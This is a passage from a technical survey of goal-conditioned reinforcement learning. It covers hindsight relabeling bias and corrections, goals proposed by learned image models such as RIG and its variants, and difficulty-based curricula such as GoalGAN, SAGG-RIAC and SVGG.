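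The bias changed how agents behaved in their test environments. In a small grid, the short route to the goal crosses an area with a 75 percent chance of stopping the robot. The HER agent overestimated the value of that route, took it, and reached the goal less often than an ordinary Q-learning agent. In another environment, robots can "freeze", which moves them to a random location and holds them there until the episode ends. Relabeling records each freeze as a one-step success at reaching the place where the robot landed, so HER learns to freeze every time.

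The freezing robot is an example of coverage without control, because its final positions are spread over the space but do not depend on the commanded goal.

### Corrections for the bias

Schramm and colleagues' correction, USHER, adds a small share of goals drawn from the whole goal space without regard to the outcome. It then weights each example to undo the distortion, using a learned estimate of how likely each goal is to come up later. If 1 percent of goals were drawn this way, successes of action A in the example above would get a weight of about 0.1 and failures a weight of 100. These weights bring the learned value back to 0.1.

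Weights that large make learning noisy, so USHER limits them. It performed best with weights kept between about 0.77 and 1.3, which would leave most of the distortion in this example uncorrected. But the example is extreme, and Schramm and colleagues report that USHER counteracted the bias in a range of environments with random outcomes without learning more slowly than HER. They also describe an earlier family of unbiased methods that doesn't use HER but learns more noisily. They argue that the proof of another published correction is mistaken because it assumes that the next state is independent of the goal, which is not true under hindsight relabeling.

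An earlier paper, *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), points out a different problem: relabeling keeps the recorded action even though the policy would probably have chosen another one for the new goal. Its method makes rewards on relabeled experience numerically larger than those on real experience, which pushes the policy towards the recorded actions. On two simulated tasks, moving an arm to a target and flicking a spinner to a target, the agent consistently needed less experience than HER.

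ARCHER would not help the agent choose between A and B. The relabeled share of successes is the same for both actions, so larger hindsight rewards raise both values by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. Lanka and Wu's diagnosis is also less of a concern for the standard Q-learning update, because that update uses only one recorded step and doesn't require the recorded action to be one the policy would choose.

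The mismatch causes error when an algorithm adds up rewards over several recorded steps before using the Q-function to estimate the rest, because the later actions may be poor ones for the new goal. In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) study this error separately from the bias caused by chance outcomes by using only deterministic environments.

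### Changing the training goals alone

Pitis and colleagues observe that, for an ideal off-policy learner, the goals the agent pursued affect learning only through the experience they add to the buffer. The goals used for training influence what the agent learns from that experience.

Maximum entropy-based prioritization (MEP), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a useful test of that influence because it changes only the training goals. It estimates how common each episode's sequence of achieved goals is, ranks the episodes from most to least common, and replays each one with a probability proportional to its rank. With four episodes, the most common gets 10 percent of the replays and the rarest gets 40 percent.

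MEP helped a HER agent somewhat with lifting a block but not in the point maze, plausibly because of what was in the replay buffer. If the arm has occasionally lifted the block a little, replaying those episodes more often gives the network a better basis for generalising to greater heights. In the maze, the desired goals were probably too far from the agent's experience for the network to generalise to them. Pitis and colleagues also added MEP to their MEGA agent, but it had little effect, possibly because that agent's achieved goals were already spread out evenly.

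But the test used a mild form of reweighting. Ranking replays the rarest episode in a large buffer at most twice as often as the average episode. If one episode in a thousand contains a lift, the share of training from such episodes rises from 0.1 percent to at most 0.2 percent. Pitis and colleagues took this rule from the published MEP code, which differs from the mathematics in the MEP paper. Stronger reweighting might have helped more with lifting, though probably not in the maze.

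When the buffer already contains useful experience, the choice of training goals can greatly affect learning speed. Luu and Yoo (2021), in *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, select episodes and hindsight goals by their temporal-difference error, the gap between the Q-function's current estimate and its training target. A large gap suggests that the network can still learn from the example. On four simulated manipulation tasks, HER needed 2.9 times as much experience as their method, and MEP needed 1.8 times as much.

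Training goals can also come from outside the episode, for example from a learned model that generates them. When Pitis and colleagues replaced their broader mix of training goals with HER's usual "future" labels, performance fell in both the point maze and a block-stacking task. They had expected goals from outside the episode to help the agent generalise between episodes.

### Updating every goal at once

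Matthews and colleagues' all-goals method, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), avoids choosing training goals by updating its value estimates for every goal from every transition. Its network takes only the state as input and outputs a grid of values, one for each combination of goal and action. With the 512 goals in Craftax, training ran only 34 percent slower than with a single goal.

In the formula for relabeled data, LEO replaces p⁺(g | s, a) with the same constant for every goal, so goals that the agent often reaches no longer get extra practice. The bias from chance outcomes should also disappear, because the outcome doesn't affect which goals LEO updates. In the earlier example, LEO would learn a value of 0.1 for action A, because it would count all 100 attempts, including the 90 failures. Craftax generates a new world for each episode and shows the agent only part of it, so this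 bias may have contributed to HER's weak results there, though the experiments do not isolate its effect.

LEO did better than the comparison methods on many hard goals but often worse on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, which has to compute values for every goal before one is chosen, whereas a standard network can devote all its computation to the commanded goal. Their remedy, Dual LEO, trains both kinds of network on the same experience and combines them. Its best version had the highest final success rate in both the full and simplified games.

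Collecting one piece of coal shows how the combination works. A standard network trained alone never learned to do it. In Dual LEO, the all-goals network learned a rough way to get coal from episodes in which the agent was pursuing other goals. When the sampler later selected coal as the goal, the agent sometimes succeeded using this rough skill, and the standard network learned from those successes to do it well. Training goals thus affected exploration indirectly, because better use of old experience changed what the agent could do when given a goal, and so what experience it collected next.

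All-goals updating needs a finite list of goals. For the ant mazes, Matthews and colleagues laid a grid over the floor and assigned each position to its nearest grid point. This would not work for goals with many dimensions, such as images. With continuous actions, the policy also needs a separate update for each goal, which cut training speed by about 70 percent.

LEO still needs a rule for proposing goals, and Matthews and colleagues use a simple one: they sample uniformly from the goals the agent has observed at least once. When the agent reaches its goal, it receives a new one and continues from where it is, so it can start from places it would rarely reach in a single attempt. LEO's advantage over the comparison methods in the full game was even larger when goals were not restricted to observed ones. Those methods learn little from an episode spent on an impossible goal, while LEO can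 learn from whatever the agent encountered along the way.

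## Goals sampled from a learned image model (RIG)

HER needs a supply of practice goals and a function that maps each state to a goal it satisfies. Both are easy to provide when a goal is a position on a table, but much harder when the agent sees only camera images and a user sets a goal by showing it a picture. Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrays are images that the robot's camera could take. Pong, Dalal and colleagues point out in *Skew-Fit* (2020) that an agent that has not yet explored does not know which images these are, so it cannot sample evenly from them.

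Measuring progress toward a goal image is also difficult. Suppose the goal image shows a small puck in one corner of a plain table. Until the puck starts to overlap its target position, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the current image and the goal image is about the same whether the puck is 10 cm or 50 cm away. A reward based on that difference gives the agent almost no guidance.

In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems with one learned model of images. They called their method reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG).

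### The variational autoencoder

The model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), made of two neural networks trained together on a set of images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder learns to rebuild the image from that code. Because the code is short, the encoder has to keep what varies between images, such as the positions of the arm and the puck, and can leave out what stays the same, such as the table.

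An ordinary autoencoder does this too, but its codes may lie anywhere, with large gaps between them. A code picked at random may then decode to nothing recognisable. In a VAE, the encoder turns each image x into a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over codes, q(z | x), and training maximises

average of log p(x | z) − β · D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the KL divergence to pull the codes towards a fixed prior p(z), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. This gathers the codes into a known region, so a code drawn from the prior usually decodes to a plausible image. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms, and Nair and colleagues set it to 5.

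RIG uses the VAE in three ways:

- **Encoding states.** The policy and the Q-function receive latent codes instead of pixels. At test time, the user's goal image goes through the same encoder.
- **Scoring distance.** The reward is −‖e(s′) − z_g‖, where e(s′) is the code of the new state and z_g is the code of the goal. It rises as the agent gets closer in latent space, so even a failed attempt provides some guidance.
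- **Proposing goals.** The codes of real images do not match the prior exactly. RIG therefore fits a new Gaussian to them, with its own mean and variance for each dimension, and draws goal codes from that. It does not need to produce a picture of the goal, because the policy and the reward both work with codes.

### The algorithm and its relabeling mix

Training proceeds as follows:

1. A simple exploration policy, such as one that acts at random, collects images. The program trains the VAE on them and fits the Gaussian to their codes.
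2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a goal code from the Gaussian.
3. The agent acts, and the program stores, relabels and learns from the transitions as in HER, but with the latent-distance reward and a different mix of training goals. The learning algorithm is TD3, a refinement of DDPG.
4. Every few episodes, the program trains the VAE further on a mixture of the first images and newer ones. Without this step, the encoder could give arbitrary codes to places it had never seen.

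In step 3, half of the training goals are new codes drawn from the model. The other half come from HER's "future" strategy. (In the published pseudocode, this second half also includes some original goals, but those came from the model in the first place.)

RIG can pair a transition with any goal the model can generate, whereas HER's "future" goals all come from the same episode. This resembles HER's "random" strategy, which performed worst of the four strategies tested in 2017, but RIG combines it with "future" goals that guarantee some examples of success. RIG's distance reward also makes unrelated goals more informative. Goals drawn from the model don't depend on what happened after the action, so using them for half the batch should reduce the bias from chance outcomes, though Nair and colleagues did not test this.

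The RIG paper tested the mix separately from the image model, on three standard robot-arm tasks where the agent knew the true state. Half of the goals came from the "future" strategy and half came uniformly from the environment's goal space. With sparse rewards, this mix did best on all three tasks. It also performed reasonably well with distance-based rewards, where HER alone often failed. Increasing the number of updates per training cycle from 64 to 256 improved the mix's performance, while HER's stayed the same or got worse.

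### What RIG achieved

In the main simulated experiments, a Sawyer robot arm with seven joints performed tasks that included reaching a position, pushing one or two pucks, and picking up a ball. Nair and colleagues trained the VAE on 100 images for reaching and 10,000 for the other tasks, and measured how far the arm and objects ended from their goals. The comparison agents were HER with a reward based on pixel error, two earlier methods that used other kinds of autoencoder, and an "oracle" given the true positions of the arm and objects.

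In results averaged over five training runs, RIG consistently beat every comparison agent except the oracle, which it nearly matched. With two pucks it did better than the oracle, probably because the oracle's reward had local optima where learning could get stuck. An agent trained with two pucks could also handle scenes with one puck or none.

These results provide more evidence about the encoding and the reward than about the goal sampler. The earlier methods had no rule for choosing practice goals, so Nair and colleagues gave them real images drawn from the same distribution as the test goals. RIG still did better, even though it practiced on goals it generated itself.

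The researchers also changed one component at a time:

| Component | Alternatives tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pixel error; a distance weighted by the encoder's certainty | Plain latent distance matched or beat both |
| Relabeling | None; "future" only; model only | The half-and-half mix matched or beat all three, and won by a large margin on pushing |
| VAE training | No training; training only during practice, every 3,000 steps | Training during practice gave a good policy, far better than an untrained VAE |

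None of these tests varied the proposed goals, so they do not show how much the sampler contributed.

RIG learned to reach goal positions on a physical Sawyer arm from camera images alone, using about 10,000 samples, or roughly an hour of practice. It almost matched the oracle and did far better than HER. Pushing a puck took about 25,000 samples. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal with RIG and 14.9 cm with HER. This version of HER again relied on pixel error, so the gap does not measure the value of RIG's relabeling or its proposed goals.

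### A sampler that imitates past visits

RIG trains its model to reproduce the images it is given. Images that appear often take up more of the latent space, so the sampler proposes common states more often than rare ones. Pitis and colleagues therefore classify RIG as sampling from the achieved goals.

Sampling goals this way does not widen coverage. Suppose 90 percent of the images show the puck in the middle of the table and 10 percent show it near an edge. A model that copies these proportions proposes an edge goal one time in ten. If the policy reaches every goal, one episode in ten ends at the edge, and a model refitted to those outcomes learns the same split. The entropy of the goals stays at 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. If the policy fails at half of the edge goals and leaves the puck in the middle, the edge share falls to 5 percent and the entropy to 0.29 bits.

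The entropy of the goals can still rise, even though RIG does nothing to favour rare states. Noise in the actions takes the agent to new states, and the fitted Gaussian matches the data only roughly, so it gives some probability to points beyond the data. It also treats each dimension of the code as independent, so it can combine values that never occurred together. Pong and colleagues note that fitting a model to visited states does not guarantee that the entropy of the goals will increase. Skew-Fit corrects this by giving rare states more weight when training the model.

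In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) tested how much this matters when exploration is hard, using four mazes seen from above and a task in which a robot arm starts hemmed in by walls. The VAE was trained on images the agent collected during practice, so the goals affected which images it was trained on, and those images affected the next goals. RIG's average goal success levelled off early in six training runs of 4 million steps each, and the agent explored and controlled only a very small part of the environment.

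DRAG, the method proposed in this study, kept RIG's rule of drawing goals from the prior but trained the VAE differently. A second network gives more weight to images that the VAE models poorly, which tend to be rare. Average goal success rose well above RIG's. This supports the view that RIG performed worse because its goals imitated past visits, although retraining the VAE also changes the encoding and the reward. The study's RIG agent also differed from the 2018 version in using another learning algorithm and a sparse reward for getting close enough to the goal code.

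### Goals the agent cannot reach

The model may also propose images that the agent can't produce. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, distinguish goals that can never exist from goals that exist but can't be reached from the current state. In their test game, an agent can't drop the sword once it has picked it up, so a scene in which it doesn't have the sword is a valid goal at the start but can't be reached after that.

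They argue that an agent trained only on goals it has experienced can badly misjudge generated ones. Their remedy includes relabeling some transitions with generated goals, so that a separate evaluator can learn which goals are unreachable. Training on goals sampled from the image model may help RIG's Q-function in a similar way. But RIG does not use the Q-function to reject goals, so it still spends whole episodes on impossible ones.

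This was a minor problem in the 2018 experiments, where the scene changed little between episodes, but it becomes serious when the objects change. If the model was trained on images of pucks in many colours, a sampled goal may show a red puck in the corner when only a blue one is on the table. The agent can move the blue puck to the corner, but it can't remove the part of the latent distance that comes from the difference in colour.

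### Conditioning goals on the scene

*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) proposed a fix called CC-RIG. Its VAE encodes the first image of each episode separately, as the context. The decoder can use the context freely, but the training objective penalises information that passes through the ordinary latent code. The code therefore tends to keep only what changes during an episode, such as the puck's position, while the context supplies the puck's colour. To propose a goal, CC-RIG draws a new code and combines it with the context of the current scene. Relabeling also keeps the context, so a transition with a blue puck only receives goals with a blue puck.

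In a simulated pushing task with a randomly coloured puck in each episode, RIG never improved on its initial random policy, while CC-RIG approached the oracle's performance. CC-RIG also approached the oracle in a navigation task with 15 possible wall layouts, where RIG levelled off at a poor result.

The gains on a physical robot were smaller. The researchers trained it on 50,000 samples, about three hours of random interaction with 20 objects, and then on a small amount of further practice. Over 10 attempts per method, the median distance between the object and its goal was 17.1 cm for RIG (standard deviation 8.2 cm) and 14.0 cm for CC-RIG (6.9 cm), a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement was clearer over 40 attempts when distance was measured between object positions in the camera image, where it fell from 94 to 57 pixels. On objects outside the training data, CC-RIG's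 median distance was 11.5 cm.

CC-RIG struggled with more varied tasks. In *What Can I Do Here?*, Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021) tested it on five real tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as opening a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. After less than five minutes of practice, it never succeeded on three of the tasks and succeeded in at most 17 percent of attempts on the other two. Their own method, which uses a more powerful image model, succeeded in between 50 and 100 percent. They attribute CC-RIG's failure partly to poor goal samples and partly to a policy that sometimes came close without finishing the task. Both methods started from about 1,000 recorded attempts that included successes on similar objects. A sampler that imitates such data proposes useful outcomes because someone chose data that already contained them.

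### Filtering goals by physics

Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, tried to rule out impossible goals more directly. Their method, PI-RIG, splits the latent code into one part for the physical state of the objects and another for their appearance, and builds physical constraints for each task into the VAE. To propose a goal, it draws candidates from the prior and scores each one on physical plausibility and on how reachable it seems from the current state. It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to the product of the two scores. Because the candidates come from the prior, common states are still proposed more often than rare ones that score equally well.

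The study compared the methods on three simulated tasks. The table gives the final distance to the target, so lower is better.

| Method | Pushing | Reaching | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-RIG | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.163 |
| RIG | 0.144 | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| CC-RIG | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.379 |
| Skew-Fit | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.258 |
| Oracle | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.160 |

PI-RIG beat RIG on all three tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. On pushing, the table shows a 10 percent reduction in distance, while the paper's learning curves show 64 percent. The paper also claims that PI-RIG beat Skew-Fit on pushing, which the table contradicts. CC-RIG did worse than plain RIG on every task, possibly because conditioning on the scene doesn't help much when the scene barely changes.

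## Goals of intermediate difficulty (GoalGAN)

RIG proposes goals that resemble what the agent has already seen, regardless of how often the agent reaches them. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held et al., 2018) instead chooses practice goals by success rate. Its sampler, GoalGAN, is designed to propose goals that the current policy reaches sometimes but not always.

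### The objective and the difficulty band

In GoalGAN's tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it comes close enough to the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 before that. Its expected total reward for goal g under policy π, written R^g(π), is therefore the probability of reaching g within the time limit. GoalGAN aims to maximise the average of R^g(π) over the test goals, which Florensa and colleagues assume are spread uniformly over the goal space. They call this average "coverage", but it measures success at reaching goals rather than state coverage.

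If the practice goals also came uniformly from the goal space, an untrained agent would fail at nearly all of them. GoalGAN instead tries to sample uniformly from a set called the goals of intermediate difficulty. For the policy π_i at iteration i, this set is

GOID_i = { g : 0.1 ≤ R^g(π_i) ≤ 0.9 }

The lower limit excludes goals that give the agent too little reward to learn from. Without the upper limit, the sampler could keep choosing from a small group of goals that the agent has already mastered.

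GoalGAN relies on three assumptions. First, a policy trained on enough goals in one area can reach the other goals there. Second, it can occasionally reach goals just outside that area. Third, some policy can reliably reach each reachable goal. The second assumption allows new goals to keep entering the range of intermediate difficulty, and the third allows goals to leave it once they are mastered.

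To save data, the program estimates success rates from the episodes it has just used for training. For most goals, these include no more than four attempts. With so few attempts, applying the limits amounts to keeping the goals at which the agent has both succeeded and failed. Any lower limit between 0 and 0.25 and any upper limit between 0.75 and 1 would give basically the same result. If a goal's true success probability is p, four independent attempts include both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

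| True success probability | Chance that the goal qualifies |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% |
| 25% or 75% | 68% |
| 50% | 88% |

The limits of the intermediate-difficulty band are therefore approximate. For example, a goal that the agent reaches 95 percent of the time still qualifies in about one check out of five.

### Generating the goals

GoalGAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce new goals inside the band. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, in this case a goal. The discriminator learns to tell the generator's samples from real examples, while the generator learns to make samples that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones.

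An ordinary GAN learns only from examples to imitate. Florensa and colleagues also give it examples to avoid, namely attempted goals that were too easy or too hard. The discriminator D minimises

average of [ y (D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + average of (D(G(z)) + 1)²

Here y is 1 if the attempted goal g was in the band and 0 if it was rejected, and G(z) is the goal that the generator makes from random numbers z. The discriminator learns to output 1 for goals in the band and −1 for rejected and generated goals. The generator minimises the average of D(G(z))², which pulls the discriminator's output for generated goals towards 0. The output is 0 where generated goals are as common as goals in the band and there are no rejected goals.

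Each iteration of training has five steps:

1. The generator produces 200 goals, and the program adds random noise to each. The program also draws 100 goals from a store of earlier ones.
2. The agent practises on these 300 goals, and the program updates the policy.
3. The program labels each goal by whether its measured success rate lies in the band.
4. The program trains the GAN on the labeled goals.
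5. The program adds new goals to the store, but only if they are far enough from those already there.

The old goals make up a third of each batch so that the policy stays able to reach them. The spacing rule in step 5 keeps the store from filling with near-duplicates. Most goals drawn at random would be out of reach at first, so the program starts by running the untrained policy and training the generator to produce goals like the states the policy visits.

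GoalGAN learns with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm that uses only experience from the current policy. It does no hindsight relabeling, so it trains on the same goals it proposes. Its learning therefore depends more on the choice of goals than learning in RIG or HER does, where even a failed episode supplies examples of success.

### Results

The main experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with eight joints and a 41-dimensional state. Each goal was a position on the floor, and the ant had 500 steps to get within half a metre of it. In the Free Ant task, the ant could move anywhere in a 10 m square. In Maze Ant, it had to move through a U-shaped corridor in a 6 m square.

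GoalGAN learned faster than all four comparison methods on both tasks, averaged over 10 training runs. Uniform sampling did very poorly because it spent too many episodes on goals that were infeasible or beyond the current policy. Adding a reward for closeness to the goal didn't help because the ant learned to stand still. The other two methods, SAGG-RIAC and asymmetric self-play, did better than uniform sampling but not as well as GoalGAN.

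The failure of uniform sampling depends on the reward being sparse. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses a minimal model of an agent learning to intercept a target. Starting with easier versions of the task helped only marginally when informative rewards were frequent, but when they were rare, the agent sometimes could not learn without such a curriculum.

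To test how much the difficulty labels contributed, Florensa and colleagues also ran a variant, "GAN fit all", that ignored the labels and trained the generator on every goal from the previous iteration. It learned more slowly than GoalGAN on both ant tasks. Its goals still moved outward because the noise added to each goal pushed some past the edge of the previous set. GoalGAN used the labels to match this expansion to what the policy could do.

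An oracle variant drew goals uniformly from the feasible area, tested each one, and kept only those of intermediate difficulty. This labeling required orders of magnitude more data. GoalGAN performed nearly as well on these tasks, even though only about 20 percent of its practice goals were of intermediate difficulty. That share stayed roughly constant as the policy improved.

In a maze with several branching paths, a simple moving point replaced the ant, which removed the difficulty of learning to walk. Average goal success rose from 0.014 at the first iteration to 0.53 at the tenth, 0.78 at the thirtieth and 0.98 at the hundredth. The generator tracked several separate clusters of suitable goals at once, although the number of clusters was not specified in advance.

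The last experiment tested what happens when few of the possible goals are feasible. The point could move only in a narrow strip, while the space of possible goals gained more dimensions. The strip filled 20 percent of the space in two dimensions, and Florensa and colleagues report that it filled 0.023 percent in six dimensions. Results were measured after 200 iterations and averaged over five runs. Uniform sampling and "GAN fit all" got much worse as dimensions were added. GoalGAN declined less because its generator concentrated on the feasible region. The reward for closeness, which had failed with the ant, gave perfect results here because the best policy was to move in a straight line.

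### What the sampler favours

GoalGAN chooses practice goals by how reliably the agent reaches them, regardless of how often it has visited them. Suppose an agent has passed through room A in a thousand episodes but reaches it only half of the time when A is the goal. It has entered room B only ten times, in the ten episodes in which B was the goal. GoalGAN keeps proposing A and drops B, while a sampler that favoured rare states would do the opposite.

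GoalGAN spreads out the states an agent visits only as a by-product of choosing goals of intermediate difficulty. In the Free Ant task, these goals formed a ring around the starting point, and the ring grew as the ant learned to walk further. Once the agent can reliably reach every goal, none of intermediate difficulty remain to push it outward, though it may still visit some states more often than others.

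A designer who wants variety has to add it separately. *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) trains robots to bend flexible objects such as cables into a given shape. It uses a learned model to simulate attempts at candidate goals and keeps those that the policy only just misses. It then adds variety by choosing a set of these goals that lie far apart.

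The criterion also treats an intermediate success rate as a sign that the agent can improve, which is wrong when chance limits success. Suppose some goals lie beyond a slippery ramp that even the best policy climbs only 60 percent of the time. These goals never leave the band, so they take up a growing share of practice as the agent masters the other goals. Eventually, all 200 of the generator's goals lie beyond the ramp, although the agent has nothing more to learn there.

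Florensa and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a reliable policy exists for every reachable goal. They call the assumption reasonable for any practical robotics problem and key to their method, which trains on each goal until the agent reaches it consistently. The assumption seems safe for a simulated ant on a flat floor, but less safe for a robot that throws objects or an agent that sees too little of its surroundings to act reliably. Recent work often avoids the problem similarly. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) selects tasks on which an agent's results vary most, but it considers only deterministic tasks and leaves random ones to future work.

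### Learning progress: SAGG-RIAC

One way to avoid goals like those beyond the ramp is to measure whether the success rate is changing. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, did this before deep reinforcement learning became common. Their method, SAGG-RIAC, divides the goal space into regions and records the robot's competence at each attempted goal, typically measured by how close it came. For the last ζ attempts in a region, it computes

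interest = | total competence in the older half − total competence in the newer half | / ζ

Because of the absolute value, the program also practices more where its competence is falling, for instance after a leg breaks. Once a region has enough attempts, the program splits it where the two parts differ most in interest, taking the parts' sizes into account.

The sampler typically chooses 70 percent of goals by picking a region with probability proportional to how far its interest exceeds the minimum, then drawing a random goal inside it. Another 20 percent come from anywhere in the space, which lets the robot discover progress in neglected regions. For the remaining 10 percent, the sampler picks an interesting region and proposes a goal close to the one where the robot did worst. Baranes and Oudeyer tested the method on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and an arm with a fishing rod. It was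 significantly more efficient than choosing goals at random, and it let the robots discover which parts of the goal space they could not reach.

A region where success stays at 60 percent would have zero interest if the measured rate didn't fluctuate by chance. Suppose competence is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and ζ is 100. A region where success rose from 40 to 60 percent between the two halves would have an average interest of about 0.10. A region that stayed at 60 percent would average about 0.04 from chance alone, so it would still get some practice, though less than under GoalGAN's rule.

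When Florensa and colleagues adapted SAGG-RIAC to the ant tasks, it explored less efficiently than GoalGAN. They attribute this to how it divides the space, because areas that already have many small regions attract more goals and split again. SAGG-RIAC's criterion for choosing goals, learning progress, was probably not the cause. When they replaced GoalGAN's difficulty band with learning progress and kept the rest of the method, the ants learned at a very similar rate. However, learning progress required extra data, because the program had to measure success on the same goal before and after an update.

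Later methods have tried to measure progress with less overhead. *TEACH* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) uses the Q-function's estimates of how well the policy will do on each goal, and favours goals whose estimates have varied most over a recent window. Chaudhary and Behera report consistent improvements over existing goal-selection methods on 11 robot-arm, robot-hand and maze tasks. They argue that a window of estimates is less sensitive to noise than a single difference, but noise also adds to the variance of the estimates, so a goal can score highly without real progress.

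### Asymmetric self-play

Asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains a second policy to find suitably difficult tasks instead of measuring difficulty directly. A policy called Alice acts first, and a policy called Bob must then repeat or undo what she did. Alice gets more reward when Bob takes longer than she did, so she benefits from tasks that are quick for her and slow for him. As Bob improves, she has to find harder ones. Because Alice has just carried out each task herself, she rarely proposes anything impossible, at least when Bob starts from the same state and has to repeat it.

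Sukhbaatar and colleagues used asymmetric self-play to aid exploration for a single target task. When Florensa and colleagues applied it to their ant tasks, it learned more slowly than GoalGAN. Their learning curves also leave out Alice's practice, which took about as many episodes as Bob's, so the method needed about twice as many episodes as the curves show. Success also depends on keeping the two policies evenly matched, which is difficult. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023) say in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* that this method usually misses many useful areas.

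### Goals as particles that repel each other: SVGG

Castanet and colleagues' own method, Stein variational goal generation (SVGG), replaces the GAN with a success predictor and a set of 100 candidate goals, called particles. The predictor D(g) is a neural network that learns from recent attempts how likely the agent is to reach goal g. The particles should settle where the following density is high:

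p(g) ∝ exp[ f(D(g)) ] · V(g)

The function f peaks at medium predicted success. V(g) estimates from the states reached so far whether g is a valid goal. The program moves each particle x_i by a small step in the direction

average over j of [ k(x_j, x_i) ∇ log p(x_j) + ∇ k(x_j, x_i) ]

where k is a similarity that shrinks with distance and both gradients are with respect to x_j. The part with log p pulls particles towards suitable goals, and the gradient of k pushes them away from each other. SVGG therefore spreads practice across all the areas of suitable difficulty, which GoalGAN has to learn to do through its discriminator.

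The two methods also differ once the agent has mastered every goal. D(g) is then close to 1 everywhere, so f no longer favours any goal and the particles spread evenly over the valid area. If the agent has forgotten how to reach some goals, its failures lower D there and draw the particles back.

Castanet and colleagues compared average goal success over four training runs on each of eight tasks. SVGG did clearly better than GoalGAN and MEGA in four point mazes and two robot-arm tasks with added obstacles. It performed about as well as they did in an ant maze and a hard pick-and-place task. When the researchers added walls partway through training, SVGG recovered its earlier performance, while GoalGAN and MEGA levelled off lower.

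GoalGAN was the weakest of the established methods in this comparison, probably because GAN training is unstable and the generator can produce invalid goals. All the agents learned with DDPG and HER. Florensa and colleagues had suggested combining GoalGAN with HER, but hindsight relabeling evidently did not make up for poor goal proposals.

SVGG still has the slippery ramp problem, since its predictor classes a goal with a 60 percent success rate as medium difficulty. Castanet and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in a random environment could get stuck on states it can't control, such as a television showing static, and suggest adding an estimate of uncertainty. They tested only goals with few dimensions.

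In *Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning*, Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues (2021) instead measured a goal's difficulty by the number of steps needed to reach it. They trained a network to predict the number of steps between two states, and proposed as goals the states in the buffer that were furthest from the start. On three robot-arm tasks and one ant task, with four runs each, this agent generally learned much faster than HER with random goals, though on most tasks both reached the same final performance.

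### Difficulty-based selection in 2025 and 2026

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses GoalGAN's limits, keeping goals with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9, but measures difficulty after the agent has had several episodes to adapt to the goal. Its method, ULEE, trains a policy that isn't told its goal and has to discover it from rewards. A separate policy searches for difficult goals, and a network predicts how hard each one is, so ULEE doesn't need to test every candidate.

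In gridworlds with four or six rooms, ULEE's policy reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals within 20 episodes as random behaviour or DIAYN, an established method for learning skills without rewards. These results are averaged over four training runs. Measuring difficulty after adaptation helped more as the tasks got harder. The difficulty limits helped when a random policy collected the candidate goals, but the variants that actively searched for hard goals performed best. On two of the three benchmarks, the agent still earned no reward on 60 percent of the tasks.

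Some researchers use the same idea to choose questions for training language models to reason. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) scores each question by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. The score peaks at p = 0.5 and is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Common training algorithms compare the reward for each attempt with the average reward for the same question, so a question that scores zero contributes nothing to the update.

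*Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes that if a predictor of p cannot tell very easy new questions from very hard ones, it may predict a 50 percent success rate for all of them, even though none is of medium difficulty. It therefore trains its selector to predict how much the results will vary across repeated attempts. The same mistake could affect any goal sampler that relies on a learned success predictor, including SVGG.

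All of these criteria rate a goal by the agent's performance on that goal. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that the value of practising a goal also includes the immediate effect on other goals and the effect on how much the agent can learn later. Choosing the goal with the fastest expected progress is optimal if all goals matter equally and both of these effects are zero. These conditions rarely hold when one network learns every goal. In a branching maze, for example, a difficulty-based sampler may pass over an easy goal that would open a new path.

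Their remedy is to ask a language model, before training starts, which goals are likely to help with which others. The sampler then gives extra weight to progress on goals that should help with many unsolved ones. They tested this in Craftax on 256 goals described in words. When only one target goal mattered, the agent made substantial progress on targets where sampling by learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. When all 256 goals mattered, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as single steps.

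## Goals spread evenly over reached states (Skew-Fit)

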